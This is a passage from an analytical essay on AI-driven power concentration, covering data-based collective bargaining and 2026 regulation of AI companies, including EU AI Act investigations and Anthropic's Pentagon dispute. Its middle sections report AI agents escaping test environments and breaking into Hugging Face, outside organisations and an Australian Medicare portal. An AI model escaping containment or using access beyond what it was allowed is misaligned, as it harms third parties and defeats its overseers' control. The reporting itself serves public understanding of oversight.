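AI could also help citizens organise. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tools for collective bargaining and AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with fast-moving institutions. Such a delegate might read a thousand-page bill overnight, find everyone the bill would harm and help them agree on a response. Delegates would help most while people still had votes, work or money to use together. The government might also read the messages citizens use to plan a protest. If enforcement were automated, there would be no soldiers to refuse to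 fire on a crowd, as soldiers have in many successful revolutions.

People might gain new leverage from the information they produce, because AI companies train their models on writing, images and records of how people behave. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) point out in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that information is expensive to create but almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. They propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool their rights and let trusted organisations negotiate with AI companies over payment, reporting and permitted uses.

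People who supply data to an AI company have more leverage when they bargain as a group. Suppose a million people supply equal amounts of data for a service worth $1 billion a year. If one of them leaves, the company loses $1,000 at most, and probably nothing, because other people's data is similar. If 600,000 leave together, the service might stop working well. Vincent and colleagues want governments to make clear that such groups do not break competition law, and they want researchers to find better ways to measure how much particular data improves a model. They prefer this to relying on regulation alone, because AI companies have political influence and rules are hard to coordinate between countries. They also doubt that open models would be enough, since the best models may stay private and running any model at scale takes capital.

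Collective bargaining over AI has already had some success. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Their leverage came from withholding their labour, and it would fall if AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors over pirated copies of their books. The authors' claim was credible only because a court could enforce their rights.

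Data has weaknesses as a source of leverage. Companies already have copies of much of what people have written, and a union cannot take them back. If AI learns mostly from its own experiments, or from material that other AI systems produce, companies will need less data from people. A government with cameras everywhere can also collect data without consent.

Owning shares in AI companies would give people an income that did not depend on their work. Widely held shares would be harder for one official to take away than a state benefit, and shareholders could vote on how a company behaved. But Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that wealth does not guarantee lasting power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy, for example, lost much of its power to industrialists. Shares are also only legal claims, so a ruler who controlled the courts and police and no longer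 needed the shareholders could take them.

Control of the machines that enforce the law therefore matters more than any source of income. If a single ruler controlled all those machines, citizens with votes, data rights and shares would still depend on his goodwill, or on whatever foreign governments could do to him.

### The three test questions

The Chinese government appears to have used surveillance to suppress unrest at a bearable cost, and perhaps to spend less on public services. The protests of 2022 showed that it did not get complete obedience. A more automated government could probably take more from its citizens at lower cost, but nobody has tested how much more.

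No government today can keep and use its power without the cooperation of many people. China needs officers to act on its surveillance, and oil states need workers, even if many of them are foreigners without political rights. Governments, like coup leaders, would stop needing so many people only if machines could do most of the work.

Institutions made a clear difference in Norway, where voters kept control of the oil wealth. In Oman, rulers' fear of revolt probably improved public services, but such fear would protect citizens much less if enforcement were automated. Elections and courts could still change the outcome, but only if the enforcement machines carried out their decisions.

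## AI companies and governments in 2026

A government that wanted to automate its army or police would need a supplier, and in 2026 a few private companies build the most capable AI. These companies know their systems better than any government does, but they sometimes lose control of them. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then revealed that Claude had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Governments' responses to these incidents, and to a dispute between Anthropic and the American military, give some evidence about whether AI companies already escape political limits.

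### Binding rules and voluntary promises

The European Union has the broadest binding powers. Since 2 August, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act against any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can have independent experts examine the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the company to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly sales or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined just for refusing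 to answer questions.

The effect of a fine depends on how likely a company thinks the fine is. Suppose a company with yearly sales of 30 billion euros could gain 200 million by skipping a safety test. The largest possible fine is 900 million, so skipping the test pays if the company puts the chance of that fine below about 22 percent. Being barred from the European market would cost the company far more, but the Commission may hesitate to order this because European customers would lose the product.

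Illinois passed a law in 2026 on audits of the most advanced AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Audits can bring outsiders into a company before anything has gone wrong, so a state does not have to wait for its own experts to notice a problem. Their value depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and who chooses them.

American federal policy relies more on voluntary measures. A June executive order set up voluntary model testing by the National Security Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on superintelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord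 to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it.

| Measure | Who can compel what | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand information, examine models, restrict sales and impose fines | Information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but no fines |
| Illinois law | The state can require audits | No known enforcement |
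| White House accord | Nobody can compel anything | Up to the companies |

AI companies sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would start training its next generation of models in January instead of November. He wanted more time to protect the models' files and improve alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had recently listed on the stock market, and its shares rose 8 percent, so investors did not obviously react badly to the delay.

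Amodei still called the delay a considerable concession, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*. He thought the leading American companies were only a few months apart. If Anthropic were 12 weeks ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would halve its lead, but a delay that applied to everyone would leave the lead unchanged. This helps explain why he also asked governments for binding rules, including a 14-day wait before a company could use a new model to build its successor.

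### Investigating the escaped agents

The Commission began to use its new powers in October. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) describes, but could not verify, a Euronews report that the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The two developers had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, according to that report, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*.

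In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, it had not penalised anyone.

The EU's AI Act exempts some research, and some lawyers think the exemption covers a company's internal tests. But the act also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the dangers of developing them, and Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes might count as a failure to do that. If companies successfully argue that internal tests are exempt, the law could fail to cover the period when an untested model is most likely to surprise its makers. The AI Office also won't have full powers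 over older models until August 2027, according to PPC Land.

The office also has few staff. Fortune (2026) reported in July that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office also took months to get access to Anthropic's hacking model, Mythos, which the company agreed to share only in June. A new whistleblower tool could help, because an employee may know things that an inspector would never think to ask about.

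Enforcement could also provoke a dispute with Washington. Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. The Commission therefore has to consider how the American government might respond, as well as how the companies will behave.

Australia held its own inquiry after an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The Straits Times reported in October that OpenAI was contrite before the inquiry but avoided full public questioning. The company had to explain itself to a country where it is not based. But it knew far more than its questioners about how the agent worked, and voters have to rely more on the inquiry's judgement when they hear less of the company's evidence. An inquiry can also only recommend new rules, not adopt them.

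On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices. The company called the suit unfair.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Defense Department wanted Anthropic to remove limits on its AI, which made their dispute nearly the reverse of these investigations. Anthropic had held a $200 million Pentagon contract since July 2025 and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

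In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a court opinion, reports that on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. The war against Iran began on 28 February, and American commanders used a targeting platform that incorporated Claude.

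On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". His department then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days. Thubron writes in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that military contractors had to certify that they were not using Claude in their Pentagon work, and that Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive this kind of label.

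Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to go to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Stops the government from enforcing a broader ban on Claude |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refuses to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion while the case continues |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Sets aside the designation made under one law |
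| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upholds the designation made under the other law, by two votes to one |

When Anthropic asked the appeals court in March to suspend the exclusion, it said it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it. The judges refused in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they thought financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a conflict.

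The later rulings differed largely because the two cases involved different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Judge Rita Lin held that this did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. The law in the Washington case concerns the risk that "any person" might manipulate how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives.

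Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law let the government blacklist a contractor for enforcing restrictions honestly and openly. Lin had gone further in August, finding that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising them.

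Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic, arguing that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI, as Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

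On 18 November the government urged the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and the request was still pending in late November.

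As of September, the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A federal court ruled that the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In December, Anthropic began offering its newest hacking model, Mythos 5.2, to approved cybersecurity teams in the American public sector. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some organisations in an earlier trial had found at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months. Anthropic has not said how many of these flaws were serious or how many have been fixed.

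So far neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has got what it originally wanted. The Pentagon could not make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, and Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business. Anthropic had little leverage, partly because the military could buy from its competitors.

At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That would have been an ordinary failure to agree on a contract. The Pentagon also told contractors not to use Claude in their military work, which made refusal much more expensive for Anthropic and for any company that might imitate it.

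The restrictions may not have been the only problem. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If that is accurate, the military accepted fairly similar limits from one of Anthropic's rivals, though the contracts may differ in important ways in their wording and in who decides what it means. The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic would change Claude to stop it from doing things the military considered authorised.

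### Dependence on governments and its limits

These events give good reason to doubt that AI companies have escaped politics. Anthropic's main defence against the Pentagon was to sue, which it could do only because the government still obeys courts at least some of the time. AI companies also need courts to enforce their contracts and protect their trade secrets. They need chips, whose export governments can restrict, and data centres, which need building permits. Data centres also need very large amounts of electricity, from power stations that are much harder to move than a company's headquarters.

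Some AI sales also require permission. The cloud service that carries Mythos 5.2 is the first place where approved customers can use it for work covered by American arms-export rules. In Europe, the Commission can influence a foreign company through its customers.

AI companies can depend on governments in these ways and still not face effective oversight. Most measures so far have come after the event, and officials had to rely heavily on what the companies told them. A government can threaten to cut off a company's customers or electricity, but it first has to know that something is wrong. Such threats are also poorly suited to enforcing a detailed rule about how to test a model.

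Governments may not want to restrain a company whose products they need. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Scott Veitch cites an argument that governments that buy surveillance technology have their own reasons to keep its workings secret. The Pentagon dispute supports this concern, since Anthropic's refusal became public because the two sides disagreed. If they had agreed to use AI for mass surveillance, the agreement might have stayed secret.

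### Doubts about democratic oversight

Veitch's main and more radical claim is that law works by sorting actions into legal and illegal ones, and that this is starting to fail for AI systems that make decisions their makers did not program. An AI system is not a legal person, so it has no legal duties to break, and punishment does not deter it. He calls this condition "a-legality". It would affect dictatorships as much as democracies, because neither could hold these systems to account.

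The events of 2026 only partly support Veitch. Nobody tried to punish the escaped agents, but the Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic without treating the agents as legal persons. The appeals court also applied a 2018 law to how Anthropic trained Claude. As long as a company owns and runs an AI system, a government can hold the company responsible. Veitch's argument would be much stronger for a system that could pay for its own computing power and had no identifiable owner.

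In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) also think that existing law misclassifies AI, but they are more hopeful about institutions. They propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies, without making the systems persons. Their proposal focuses on the kinds of power each actor has, such as economic power or influence over what people know, and on how the others can check it. They want to spread this oversight among many institutions at different levels, as in a federal system.

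Their complaint that regulators usually get involved after a company has made its main design choices fits the dispute over the EU's research exemption. But their remedy may make it easier for an AI system's owner to blame the system, if officials come to see it as an actor in its own right. The proposal also assumes a liberal democracy whose institutions can already divide power, so it helps less where one ruler controls all of them.

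### When the government controls the company

Stronger government control could itself concentrate power. In its October petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The company has an interest in saying so, but the former officials similarly warned that this and later administrations could punish any company that fell out of favour.

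Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic refused, could both make a government less dependent on its citizens and soldiers. A supplier that refuses to provide them is therefore a check on power. If the government can ruin that supplier, other suppliers will be less likely to refuse.

But nobody elected Amodei, and a democracy has good reason not to let a private company decide what its army may do. Company leaders could also misuse that control, even to attempt a coup. OpenAI's statement of principles says companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

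A legislature could settle some of this by banning particular military uses of AI. A contract that allowed "any lawful use" would then exclude those uses, whichever company supplied the AI and whoever was president. Legislators and judges would still need to know how the military was using the AI, and much of that information is classified.

### The three test questions

AI companies could build and sell very capable systems largely on their own terms in 2026, and by early December the EU had not fined any of them over the summer's break-ins. But they could not take everything they wanted without intolerable consequences. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work because it insisted on its terms, though it was willing to accept that loss.

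In 2026, AI companies could not keep and use their technology without the cooperation of chipmakers, power companies, employees and paying customers, all of whom operated under laws that the AI companies did not control.

Institutional limits changed some outcomes. The EU obtained documents that the companies had not volunteered, and a California court overturned one of the Pentagon's two designations. The EU negotiated access to Mythos after months of delay, but negotiation failed to settle Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. There is less evidence that governments made the AI systems themselves safer, since Anthropic's decision to delay training was voluntary.
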